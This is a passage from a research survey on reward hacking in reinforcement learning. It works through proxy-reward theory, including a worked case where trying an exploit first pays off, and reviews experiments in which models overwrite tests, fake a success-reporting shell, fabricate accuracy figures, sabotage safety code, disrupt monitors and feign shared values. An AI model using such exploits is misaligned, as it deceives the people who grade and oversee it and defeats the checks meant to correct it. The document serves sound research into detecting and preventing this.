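Suppose the reference policy chooses left and right equally often. Both rewards then have a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 25.25, and their covariance is 24.75, so their correlation is 24.75 / 25.25, or about 0.98. Within each environment, the correlation is −1. A model that maximises the proxy goes left every time and lowers its true return from 5.5 to 5, the lowest possible value. The overall correlation is high only because both rewards are higher in B than in A, and the model has no control over which environment it gets.

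The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues give with their definition still holds here. Moving from the reference policy to always going left gives a χ² of 1. The proxy gain is 0.5, which is only about 0.1 standard deviations because the gap between A and B inflates both the standard deviation and the correlation. Their formula gives a lower bound of about −0.505 on the change in true return, and the actual change is −0.5. The later bound by Liu and colleagues is exactly −0.5. It would therefore be a mistake to take a pooled correlation of 0.98 as a sign of a good proxy without also calculating the bound.

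This effect doesn't require large rewards. It also occurs when most attempts earn about 0.9 in an easy environment and about 0.1 in a hard one. Training that subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task removes the differences between environments, so the model learns only from the comparisons in which the proxy is wrong. A designer who uses correlation to check graders should calculate it separately for each environment.

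### Hiding the environment from the model

So far, the policy's input has included the label of its environment. In practice, a language model's input includes the instructions and files but often not the grader. Two repositories may look alike even though one has hidden tests for a single leap day and the other for twenty. The label that matters here is the kind of grader, which the model can't observe.

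Authors differ on whether a contextual MDP lets the agent see the context. In *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017), the agent observes the context before each episode. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the context as hidden, which makes the problem a special kind of partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent's observations may reveal only part of the state. In a mixture with hidden labels, the label is the only part of the state that the agent doesn't see.

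A hidden label forces the model to behave the same way in environments it can't tell apart. The earlier example of graders that scored on different scales shows the effect when each episode is a single choice. In A, the true reward is 1 for going left and 0 for going right. In B, it is 0.2 for going right and 0 for going left. A model that sees the label gets an average true reward of 0.6. One that doesn't see it gets 0.5 by always going left or 0.1 by always going right, but the proxy ranks always going right first because it makes rewards in B ten times too large. The hidden label therefore creates a tradeoff between the environments even if the model has unlimited capacity.

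Hiding the label can also help. Suppose the true reward in both environments is 1 for going right and 0 for going left. The proxy in A is backwards and gives 1 for going left, while the proxy in B gives 10 for going right. A model that sees the label will go left in A, which is an exploit. A model that doesn't see it can only choose a single probability p of going right in both. Its true return is p and its proxy return is 0.5 + 4.5p, so the two always rise together and the pair is unhackable. The earlier result, that a flaw in one environment is a flaw in the mixture, therefore fails when the model has to use the same policy in both. Hiding the label can never create a hackable pair, because a model that sees the label can ignore it and so already has every policy available to a model that doesn't.

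### Learning during an episode

A model that can't see the label may still infer it. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) describes an agent that sees everything except its task, which is drawn at the start of an episode and then held fixed. To act optimally, the agent needs only the current state and its belief, which is the probability of each task given what has happened so far. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the task's weight times the chance of seeing those events in that task. For example, suppose 60% of graders are lax and reject a certain exploit one time in ten, and the rest are strict and always reject it. After one rejection, the probability that the grader is lax falls from 0.60 to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40), or about 0.13.

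Putting the belief or the full history into the state turns the partially observed problem back into an ordinary MDP, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its reward for an action is the average reward under the current belief. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) illustrates this with a newly hatched caterpillar. It can eat the weed it is sitting on for a certain reward of 21, or lose 5 in reward by crawling to a nearby bush, which is the better food source 10% of the time. One bite shows whether the bush is better, and the caterpillar can then stay there or go back to the weed for good. It should try the bush if it gives enough weight to future rewards, even though the bush is probably worse, and stay on the weed if it discounts them heavily.

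A policy in this larger problem is a rule for learning, because it specifies what to do after every possible history. Meta-reinforcement learning searches for such rules by training an agent on many tasks and counting all the reward it earns in each one, including while it is still identifying the task. Exact planning over beliefs is generally intractable, as *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, so existing methods use a network with memory to learn an approximate belief. *VariBAD* (2019) trains the belief and the policy together, which makes planning unnecessary at test time. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even an ideal agent of this kind usually earns less reward at first than one that already knows its environment, because it has to explore.

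A language model can read the record of its session, so it could learn in the same way. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Bayes-adaptive view to chains of thought. It proves that the best return requires no backtracking when the problem is fully known, but that when the problem is uncertain, an adaptive policy can do exponentially better than any fixed one. Its example has four equally likely answers, only one of which is rewarded. The best fixed policy gets an average reward of 1/4, while a policy that tries the answers in turn and rules out the failures gets 1. The example assumes that the model sees the reward after each attempt and that wrong attempts carry no penalty. A deployed model receives no reward while it reasons, so the paper's method trains the model to judge its progress from what it has written.

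Flawed rewards can damage a learning rule as well as ordinary behaviour. Lidayan and colleagues trained an agent on pairs of slot machines, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. The agent had ten pulls and didn't know which machine was better. In one version, training added a bonus equal to the number of pulls of whichever machine had paid out first. The bonus was meant to stop the agent from exploring too much, but it made the agent explore too little. If the poor machine happened to pay first, the bonus favoured pulling it regardless of what it paid later. Each episode used a new pair, so the agent applied the bad rule to machines it had never played.

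This is a small-scale version of an exploit that carries over, although the new pairs came from the same distribution as the old ones. The paper also proves a remedy: a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best learning rule unchanged if and only if it equals γ × new score − old score, for some score of the history. These bonuses cancel out over time, so every learning rule receives the same total. When the slot-machine bonus was rewritten in this form, it sped up training and the agent still reached the best strategy. The theorem covers bonuses that designers add to a correct reward, so it doesn't help when the grader itself is wrong.

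### Environments that training never included

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, extend the Bayesian view to environments not seen in training. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters to feed them. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better, even though that was the worse method in every training zoo.

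The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot is uncertain how to read it. Ghosh and colleagues represent this uncertainty as an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge and not from chance in the environment. Training gives the agent evidence D. Bayes' rule combines D with a prior, the agent's initial probabilities, to give a posterior P(M | D) over the MDPs it might be facing. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP draws one MDP from this posterior and keeps it fixed. The agent sees the state but not which MDP it is in.

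By their Proposition 5.1, if nature draws the true MDP from the prior, a policy's expected return at test time is its return in the epistemic POMDP:

J(π) = the average of J_M(π) over M drawn from P(M | D).

The proof takes one line because both sides are the same average. The proposition is useful because it turns the vague question of how to behave in a new environment into a well-defined problem. It depends on having the right prior, and it applies to any reward, including a flawed one.

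Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy can be optimal in almost every environment and still do worse on average than acting at random. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in 99% of environments and loses 150 per step in the rest, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of environments, but it loses 0.51 per step on average. Choosing at random between acting and doing nothing, with equal probability, loses half as much. Doing nothing is better on average than either, although it is optimal in only 1% of environments.

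They also show that the best policy may not be optimal in any single environment. In their construction, one action earns 1 in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, and another action does the reverse. If the two environments are equally likely and the policy has no memory, the best choice is to take neither action and earn 0. The same arithmetic applies to exploits. A model might face two kinds of grader, each rewarding an exploit that the other punishes. As long as the model can't tell the graders apart, it might do best by working honestly.

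### Trying the exploit first

In other cases, the best response to an unknown grader is to test it. The following example applies Proposition 5.1 to a proxy reward, using invented numbers. A model that has finished training gets a new coding task. It can submit an exploit, which carries no penalty, or write an honest fix, which always works but takes long enough to carry a penalty of 0.2. An accepted submission earns a reward of 1. A lax grader accepts the exploit and a strict one rejects it. After a rejection, the model can try again.

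The model has seen lax graders in 5 of its 8 training environments. If it started by treating every possible share of lax graders as equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the next grader is lax is (5 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. The table shows each policy's expected proxy return, with and without a penalty of 0.4 for a rejected submission, and the share of attempts that end in a working fix.

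| Policy | Proxy return, no penalty | Proxy return, penalty of 0.4 | Working fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix honestly | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| Try the exploit, fix honestly if it fails | 0.92 | 0.76 | 40% |
| Try the exploit, then give up | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0% |

Without a penalty, trying the exploit first is the best policy, and it remains the best as long as the penalty is below

q × k / (1 − q),

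where q is the probability of a lax grader and k is the cost of honest work. Here the limit is 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.3, so a penalty of 0.4 reverses the order. The limit rises with q, so a model that has met many lax graders needs a heavier penalty. It also rises with k, so harder tasks do too.

This result depends on the second chance. If the model can submit only once, the exploit earns 0.6 and the honest fix earns 0.8, so honest work is better even without a penalty. Hidden tests that run once, at the end of an attempt, have this advantage over a grader that reports each rejection and lets the model continue. The model can also avoid a penalty for failed attempts if it can find out which kind of grader it faces, perhaps by looking through the files, and use the exploit only where it works. If finding out reduces its reward by 0.05, it earns 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87.

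Experiments with current models fit parts of this picture. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text games with deliberate loopholes. For most models and games, the rate of hacking rose steadily with difficulty, as expected if honest work takes more effort in harder games. When models kept a memory from one game to the next, those that had started hacking tended to continue. They may have learned from success that the loophole was open, or they may have simply copied their own earlier moves, so the experiment doesn't show whether they were weighing probabilities.

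### What the two rewards leave open

The example gave the model a prior in which graders resemble one another. Another prior treats each new grader as a separate coin toss, so the chance of a lax one is 0.5 no matter what happened in training. Suppose the penalty for a rejected submission is 0.25. Honest work earns 0.80 under either prior. Trying the exploit first earns 0.82 under the first prior, so the model should try it, but only 0.775 under the coin-toss prior, so the model should work honestly. The two cases have the same training environments, graders and penalty, and differ only in the assumption about how old environments bear on new ones.

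The class of policies matters just as much. If a model has an independent policy for each environment, nothing transfers, so training on the date task leaves its behaviour on PDF questions unchanged. An environment left out of training has a weight of zero, so every behaviour there gives the same training return. At the other extreme, a model could have a single probability of cheating that applies in every environment. If training on the date task raises this probability to 0.95, the model will try to mislead the PDF judge 95% of the time, even if the judge is excellent and the attempts never succeed. Real networks lie between these extremes, since they share parameters but can also distinguish one prompt from another.

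The learning algorithm affects how well an agent does on new cases, even when the evidence and the training scores are the same. Ghosh and colleagues made labelling clothing pictures into a game in which an agent keeps guessing until it is right and loses a point for every wrong guess. Standard reinforcement learning produced an agent that kept repeating its first wrong guess on new pictures. A second agent switched to random guesses after a mistake, and a third worked through the labels from the most to the least likely. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, but the standard agent did worst on new ones.

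In a further test on four video games, Ghosh and colleagues roughly approximated a solution to the epistemic POMDP by training four linked policies on overlapping samples of the levels and combining them. The combined policy beat a standard method on new levels in three of the games. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard method's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it started with.

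A definition that includes changes to the policy is closer to what happens in training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines reward hacking as a single policy update that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If an update on the date task also led the model to deceive the PDF judge successfully, it would meet this definition in the PDF environment. Predicting whether the update will have that effect requires knowing how the model's parameters connect the two tasks.

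## Experiments on exploits that carry over to new tasks

Researchers can't yet identify that connection from a model's parameters, so they look for it by experiment. They train a model on graders with known flaws and then test it on other tasks. The best comparison is with a copy trained the same way on graders without those flaws. Most experiments only compare the model with itself before training, so their figures may include changes that training without the flaws would also have caused.

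It also matters which behavior carries over. A model might repeat a trick from training on new tasks, or use tricks that training never rewarded. It might also start to lie or sabotage where there is no score to gain. This last possibility is the most worrying, and the evidence on it is the most mixed.

### Early experiments

A 2024 experiment used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and eight sets of multiple-choice tasks, four for training and four for testing. In one training set, a user asks about something they didn't see happen, and the model scores by giving the answer the user believes instead of the true one. The test sets offered more serious exploits. In one, the model chooses between a correct program that fails a faulty test and a chain of if-else statements that passes every test. In another, the model sorts someone's email and scores by hiding a message that accuses the model of serious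 misconduct.

In each of 15 training rounds, the model wrote five answers to every prompt, and the experimenters fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The exploit rate on the test sets rose to 2.6 times its starting value on average, but the gain was 19 percentage points for the choice of program and only 1 point for the email task. In its private reasoning, which the grader never saw, the model also thought more often about what the user believed and how its answer would score. Training may have strengthened the habit of thinking about the score most because it earns reward in all four training sets, while a particular trick may earn reward in only one. The experimenters did not test whether the reasoning caused the transfer.

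The second part of the experiment replaced trial and error with imitation. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned from answers that GPT-4 had written while seeking approval, and its exploit rate on new sets was 1.3 to 2 times that of the best baseline. One baseline learned from GPT-4's honest answers instead, which makes the comparison cleaner than in the first part. The effect also appeared when the experimenters put 20 examples in the prompt instead of training the model. At least some transfer therefore requires no lasting change to the model, which can continue a pattern it picks up from examples.

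In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on tasks with increasingly serious exploits, from flattery to altering a checklist of its own work. They then gave it its first chance to rewrite the code that computed its reward, which was far more serious misconduct than anything in training. The model did so in only 45 of 32,768 trials, but a model that had skipped the earlier stages never did.

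### Repeating a trick from training

Some exploits, like the marker that skips difficult tests, work on nearly any task with the same kind of grader. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom made three such exploits available to models training on programming-contest problems. A solution can return an object that compares as equal to anything, stop the program with a success code before the tests run, or add a configuration file that rewrites the test report. None of these requires reading the problem, so one exploit can spread across thousands of environments.

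A trick can also pass from one model to another through training data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment in which a model must combine a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. One file holds the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and another holds the test. The model can edit both, so it can cheat by making the test always return "True" or by changing the target to an easier one. A separate program checks the answer against the original problem, which gives an exact true reward.

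Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%, had passed by cheating. Without such examples, only two of eight open models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then took the models that hadn't learned to cheat and trained them to imitate o4-mini's solutions before reinforcement learning on new problems. After the imitation stage, these models still almost never cheated, so a check at that point would have found almost nothing wrong. But several learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two ended with cheating rates above 96%.

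The examples seem to have taught a particular trick as well as a willingness to cheat. A 7-billion-parameter model that had imitated o4-mini cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that discovered cheating by itself always changed the target number, although both tricks earn the same reward. The comparison isn't clean, because the models differ in size as well as in training, but the result is consistent with o4-mini's own cheating, which included tampering with the test.

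The share of cheating examples also affected how much models cheated. In another test with three small models, Khalifa and colleagues held the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheating ones. Two of the models settled at cheating rates of about 0.19 and 0.40 with the smallest share, and at 0.45 to 0.52 with the larger shares. The third reached about 0.8 in every case, but more slowly with the smallest share. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat in the main experiment, although it saw the same examples and trained on the same environment and reward as the models that did. A theory based only on the environment and the two rewards cannot explain this difference between models.

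### Using tricks that training never rewarded

Khalifa and colleagues gave their trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. The Countdown tricks of editing a test file or a target had no direct counterpart here, but a model could write the visible answers into its code, much like the policy that hard-codes 29 February 2024. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that did this rose from 0.03 to 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0.04 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 0.03 after imitation and reached 0.17 only after reinforcement learning.

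Getting worse at honest programming could also raise these shares, because they leave out solutions that fail the visible tests, but it is unlikely to explain much of the change. If 3 of every 100 passing solutions cheat at first, the number of honest ones would have to fall from 97 to about 5 before the same 3 made up 38%. A more serious concern is that the figures compare the trained models with the same models before training, which doesn't separate the effect of rewarded cheating from that of extra training. The closest thing to a control is a version of the Countdown training that cut the reward for detected cheating. As the cut grew, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 0.38 to 0.15, which suggests that rewarded cheating caused much of the increase.

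Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a disposition to exploit the proxy, not a specific technique. The change of trick rules out simple copying, but both tricks pass a test with code that doesn't solve the problem, and the base models already hard-coded answers sometimes. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened a family of related coding shortcuts, which is narrower than a disposition to exploit any grader. The authors leave open whether the effect extends beyond code.

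*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward hacking carries over between coding and sycophancy. Its "Hacker" is a language model trained against a fixed reward model. After training only on gaming code tests, it gave in to a user's mistaken disagreement in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2%. After training only on this kind of sycophancy, its rate of gaming code tests rose from 4.2% to 28.3%. The starting rates match those the paper reports for Llama-2-7B. Hard-coding a test and agreeing with a mistaken user are very different actions, so a shared coding trick can't explain the change.

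However, the training rewarded the Hacker for concealment as well as for a high score, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not do directly. A second network, the "Auditor", tried to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity, and the Hacker earned more when it escaped notice. The baseline was also the model before reinforcement learning. A second copy trained to code honestly would have shown how much sycophancy rises without any gaming of tests.

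Fine-tuning on harmless exploits can lead to more harmful ones. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and several other models on over a thousand examples of gaming the score on short, low-stakes tasks such as writing a poem. The models then exploited graders in new settings, including some with more serious exploits. In another experiment, after GPT-4.1 was trained on exploits that caused only minor harm, drawn from a set of 8,993 machine-written tasks, its rate of successful exploits that required serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised its rate of exploits that had to evade oversight from 23% to 50%.

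One of these tasks puts the model in charge of a drone that surveys a burnt warehouse and earns a point for each hot spot in its thermal images. The drone carries a small welding torch, so the model can light a fire and photograph it. Using the torch adds a line to the flight log that carries a 100-point penalty, but the model can delete that line before uploading the log. The prompt explains the scoring and forbids using the torch. The tasks cover many subjects, but each prompt describes the scoring and lists the available commands, so a model could learn how to read this kind of puzzle and apply that to all of them. The prompts also tell the model how its grader works, so it doesn't have to find out for itself.

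Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, turned laws and company rules into 72 simulated environments. In one, a traveller scores by reaching a destination cheaply under an airline's conditions. The model's plan included booking a longer route and getting off at the connection, taking only hand luggage so that no suitcase would go on to the final stop, and not using frequent-flyer accounts for such bookings. The plan touched on nine of the ten rules in the environment's list of later amendments. The researchers rewarded plans that scored well in the simulation and did not ask the model for loopholes.

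Thirty-two of the environments use real rules with known loopholes, 20 contain invented loopholes, and the other 20 retell the invented ones in fictional worlds. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained only on the real rules, and its best checkpoint found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes in the invented and fictional sets than models trained directly on those sets. Direct training found about 52% of the loopholes in each set, so the best checkpoint found at least 67%. But the untrained model, given the same number of attempts as direct training, had already found 60.6% in the fictional set and 44.2% in the invented one, so much of the advantage in the fictional set comes from the weakness of direct training. Choosing the best checkpoint also inflates the result. The experiment shows that skill at finding loopholes can transfer, but this skill is different from a willingness to use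 them in work where the designers plainly want something else.

The most extensive experiment on varied coding exploits gave mixed results. In 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b were trained with reinforcement learning on a large collection of environments with many different flaws. The models weren't told about the flaws, but both found them fairly easily with the help of a curriculum that encouraged exploration. They overwrote tests, read the expected answers from files, and replaced standard programs with fakes. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Kimi cheated less, most often by hard-coding the expected outputs, and never stated that it was cheating.

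The designers tried to keep the models from relying on a few all-purpose tricks. In one environment, the model could not overwrite many of the tests or treat them as special cases, so cheating was meant to require thought about each problem. GPT-OSS got around this by replacing the command shell with a program that always reports success. This single trick worked on every problem, even though the flaws were varied. A collection of environments can therefore be much less diverse for the model than it looks to its designers.

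After training, both models attempted exploits on new tasks much more often than before. These tasks included a chess game against a strong engine, the tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, and ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and only cheating can pass them. The rate rose even on the non-coding tasks in *School of Reward Hacks*. In a task about speeding up parallel calculations, the intended exploit was to acquire extra processors, but GPT-OSS instead did the long calculations before the timer started.

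But the transfer was inconsistent. Exploit rates rose most in tasks that resembled the training environments or made the scoring obvious. In other tasks, including one very like a training environment, the models often stopped after trying their first idea, or misjudged what would earn reward. In a maze task, the file that computed the reward was accessible to any model that looked through the folders. The models rarely looked, but they exploited the reward when they did. The same happened in a number-guessing task. A mild penalty on long answers during training may have discouraged the models from exploring.

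Comparing finished models gives broader but weaker evidence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on long tasks with files and a command line. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but V3 was trained from it mainly with supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly on the base model. V3 exploited the grader in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap. The gap appeared in all four kinds of task.

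| Task family | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Processing data | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Investigating logs | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Speeding up programs | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Reconstructing records | 0.5% | 13.5% |

In one case, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the script that checked submissions, found that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. Thaman calls the comparison between R1-Zero and V3 observational because their whole post-training differs. The comparison also lacks the base model's exploit rate. If that rate was already high, V3's fine-tuning may have lowered it and reinforcement learning may have added little. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many of R1-Zero's training tasks had exploitable graders, so the difference in exploit rates can't show that exploits in training caused the exploits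 on the benchmark.

### Misconduct away from the grader

Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported it in models, including GPT-4o, that they had fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user. The models also gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, though the training examples contained neither. This was not reward hacking, because the models imitated examples and received no reward during this training, but it raised the question of whether learning to cheat a grader could have the same effect.

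In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model knowledge of some exploits, either in its prompt or through invented articles that described them, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to exploit the tests. It also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged code for safety research, and pretended to share its trainers' values while reasoning about other goals. None of these other behaviors could earn reward in the coding environments. Several changes to training reduced the wider misconduct, including inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable.

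Anthropic's models and environments are not public, so Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, rebuilt the experiment with open ones. They used Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. In the prompted version, they described three exploits in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. In the document version, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers about the exploits, and didn't mention the exploits in its later prompts. The coding problems were hard enough that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%, so honest attempts rarely earned a reward.

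All four models learned to exploit the tests in the prompted version. In the document version, only the two Olmo models did, not the two GPT-OSS models. Golechha and colleagues then measured four kinds of misconduct: harmful answers to Betley and colleagues' questions, worrying answers to questions about alignment, disrupting a monitor, and framing a colleague. The table gives the rates for some of the highest-scoring runs.

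| Model and version | Betley questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
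| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Most of the misconduct is in one or two columns. In the first Olmo 7B run, framing a colleague accounts for 65 of the 77 percentage points in the row. A model that had become generally malicious should misbehave in every column. Rates of framing a colleague also differ by 26 points between the two Olmo 7B runs, which were trained identically except for the random seed.

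Unlike most of the others, this experiment includes a control copy of each model that went through the same reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled. In the prompted version, most models disrupted monitors and framed colleagues more often than their control copies did, but GPT-OSS 120b hardly differed from its copy. In the document version, the increase in overall misconduct was clear for Olmo 32B but uncertain for Olmo 7B, whose control copy had also drifted towards misconduct. Some runs combined the documents with the prompts because of a configuration mistake. These runs produced the most extreme individual examples, but GPT-OSS 120b's overall misconduct score in them was significantly lower than that of its comparison models.

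Golechha and colleagues also had to change how misconduct was measured. The original judge counted confused or empty answers as misconduct, which worked for Claude but not for smaller models that sometimes write gibberish. The team replaced it with a stricter judge and dropped two of the six original tests. One asked about the model's goals, and the old judge had treated "I do not have goals" as a bad sign. The other required the model to decode a cipher, which most open models can't do. Some of the difference between the two laboratories' results may therefore come from how they measured misconduct.

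The experiment with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b found even less. After training on the varied coding exploits, both models cheated frequently but scored about zero on the six tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training. Questions about character and long conversations with the models also turned up nothing.

The experimenters then tried to cause wider misconduct on purpose. Partway through training, they told the models that exploiting the grader was unacceptable and a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. A model that learns to defy instructions it associates with being good might become defiant in other situations too. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, while the tests of wider misconduct barely changed. The models never mentioned the warning in their transcripts, so they may have learned to ignore the text without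 learning anything about defiance.

### Why the results disagree

One possible reason is the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning. Both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b became broadly misaligned after imitating insecure code, so the models are capable of it. In imitation, someone else writes the examples, and they may be out of character for the model. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does, which may leave its character more intact. But reinforcement learning sometimes does more harm than imitation. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, its average misconduct rose by only about 4 percentage points, and some of their reinforcement learning runs reached higher levels. Insecure code also harms a user, while a faked test result deceives a grader, so these comparisons differ in the behavior being trained as well as the training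 method.

The documents that describe exploits could matter because they may teach the model to see "reward hacking" as a single, bad category of behavior. A model that then notices itself reward hacking might infer that it is a bad model. In the open reproduction, the documents alone raised the misconduct scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120b before any reinforcement learning, though MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. Some of the misconduct in those models may therefore come from the documents rather than the cheating. Both laboratories also found misconduct in the prompted version, which had no documents, so the documents can't be necessary. However, the prompts also named the exploits. Only the Kimi and GPT-OSS experiment left the models to discover exploits without any description, and it found almost no wider misconduct.

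Training on more tricks could increase or reduce misconduct. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model can easily memorise three tricks, but that many varied ones would force it to learn something general and so misbehave more. The Kimi and GPT-OSS experiment used many tricks and found less misconduct, which counts against this prediction. The result suggests instead that a model with one trick comes to see itself as a cheat, while a model with many learns a separate technique for each situation. However, this explanation came after the result, and GPT-OSS's fake command shell shows that the tricks were less varied than planned. Neither experiment trained the same model on few and many tricks with everything else held fixed. Khalifa and colleagues' test with 2,000 examples varied the share of cheating in this way, and the same design would work for the number of tricks.

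Training mostly on code can explain some of the uneven spread of exploits. Kimi and GPT-OSS cheated much more in software tasks than elsewhere, which fits with their having learned software tricks. Training on code doesn't explain why they showed so little wider misconduct, because MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained on code and found plenty of it. Beigi and colleagues also started with code in the training that led to their sycophancy result, but they used adversarial training, which makes the result hard to compare.

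The models also differ. Claude may associate cheating with bad character more strongly than open models do, or its character may be more consistent across situations, so that changing one part of it affects the rest. Golechha and colleagues propose testing this by giving an open model character training before reinforcement learning. Model choice can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-OSS 20B showed some misconduct in the reproduction.

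The experiments also differ, less obviously, in whether training penalised the model for drifting from the starting model's word probabilities. With a higher penalty, Olmo models still learned to cheat, but more often wrote reasoning that appeared to solve the problem honestly. Wider misconduct was also less common. Perhaps a model that doesn't put the cheating into words has less to generalise from, or perhaps its misconduct is harder to detect. The Kimi and GPT-OSS experiment had no such penalty, and GPT-OSS wrote openly about cheating, so hidden reasoning is unlikely to explain that experiment's clean results.

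Published results probably overstate how easily the effect appears, because failed attempts to produce it have tended to go unpublished. But the training behind the Kimi and GPT-OSS result may have been too short or poorly tuned, especially for Kimi, and the last part of the GPT-OSS run produced random text and had to be discarded. Current evidence best supports the view that cheating in reinforcement learning can lead to wider misconduct but often doesn't. Anthropic's result came from the most realistic training environments of the three experiments, so the weaker results in open models are not a reason to dismiss it.

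### A toolkit or a general disposition

A model can cheat on a new task because a trick it has already learned happens to work there, or because it has a general disposition to get reward by whatever means it finds. Learned tricks should help most on tasks that resemble training, while a general disposition should raise exploit rates fairly evenly wherever a grader has a flaw. The patchy results for Kimi and GPT-OSS favour learned tricks, with some ability to invent new ones. The transfer between code and sycophancy that Beigi and colleagues found favours something more general.

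An overall exploit rate is a poor way to decide between them because it combines two probabilities:

exploit rate = chance of finding an exploit × chance of using it once found.

A model that finds an exploit in 5% of attempts and uses it 90% of the time cheats in 4.5% of attempts. So does a model that finds one in 90% of attempts and uses it 5% of the time. Measuring only how often they cheat can't distinguish the two, but getting better at finding exploits would make the first model cheat far more often and barely change the second.

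Like the first model, Kimi and GPT-OSS seldom explored the maze and number-guessing tasks enough to find the exploit, but tended to use it when they did. Their low exploit rates on these tasks may therefore reflect poor exploration, and are weak evidence that they lacked a disposition to cheat. The large increases for GPT-4.1 fit the same explanation. Its prompts described the scoring and listed the commands, which made the exploit easy to find, so the rate mostly measured the model's willingness to use it. If this is right, the experiments disagree partly because their tests differ in how much the model must discover for itself.

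An experimenter can measure the split by pointing out the flaw in some copies of a task, leaving the model to find it in others, and comparing both with the rates before training. If training has given the model only a toolkit, it should use the flaws it is told about more often when they resemble those in its training. If training has given it a general disposition, its use of such flaws should rise in all tasks, including those without code. Even then, a high rate wouldn't show that the model was responding to the reward, since it might have learned to use any shortcut it sees. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change what the model believes the grader rewards while keeping the rest of the task the same, as Højmark and colleagues do.

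## Errors shared by environments with the same grader

A model can use one trick to cheat in hundreds of environments if they share a flaw. Many do, because engineers reuse graders. For example, a single program may run the tests for thousands of repositories, and a single AI judge may mark answers in every subject.

### Errors that repeat

For a behaviour b in environment i, the proxy error is

eᵢ(b) = Pᵢ(b) − Tᵢ(b),

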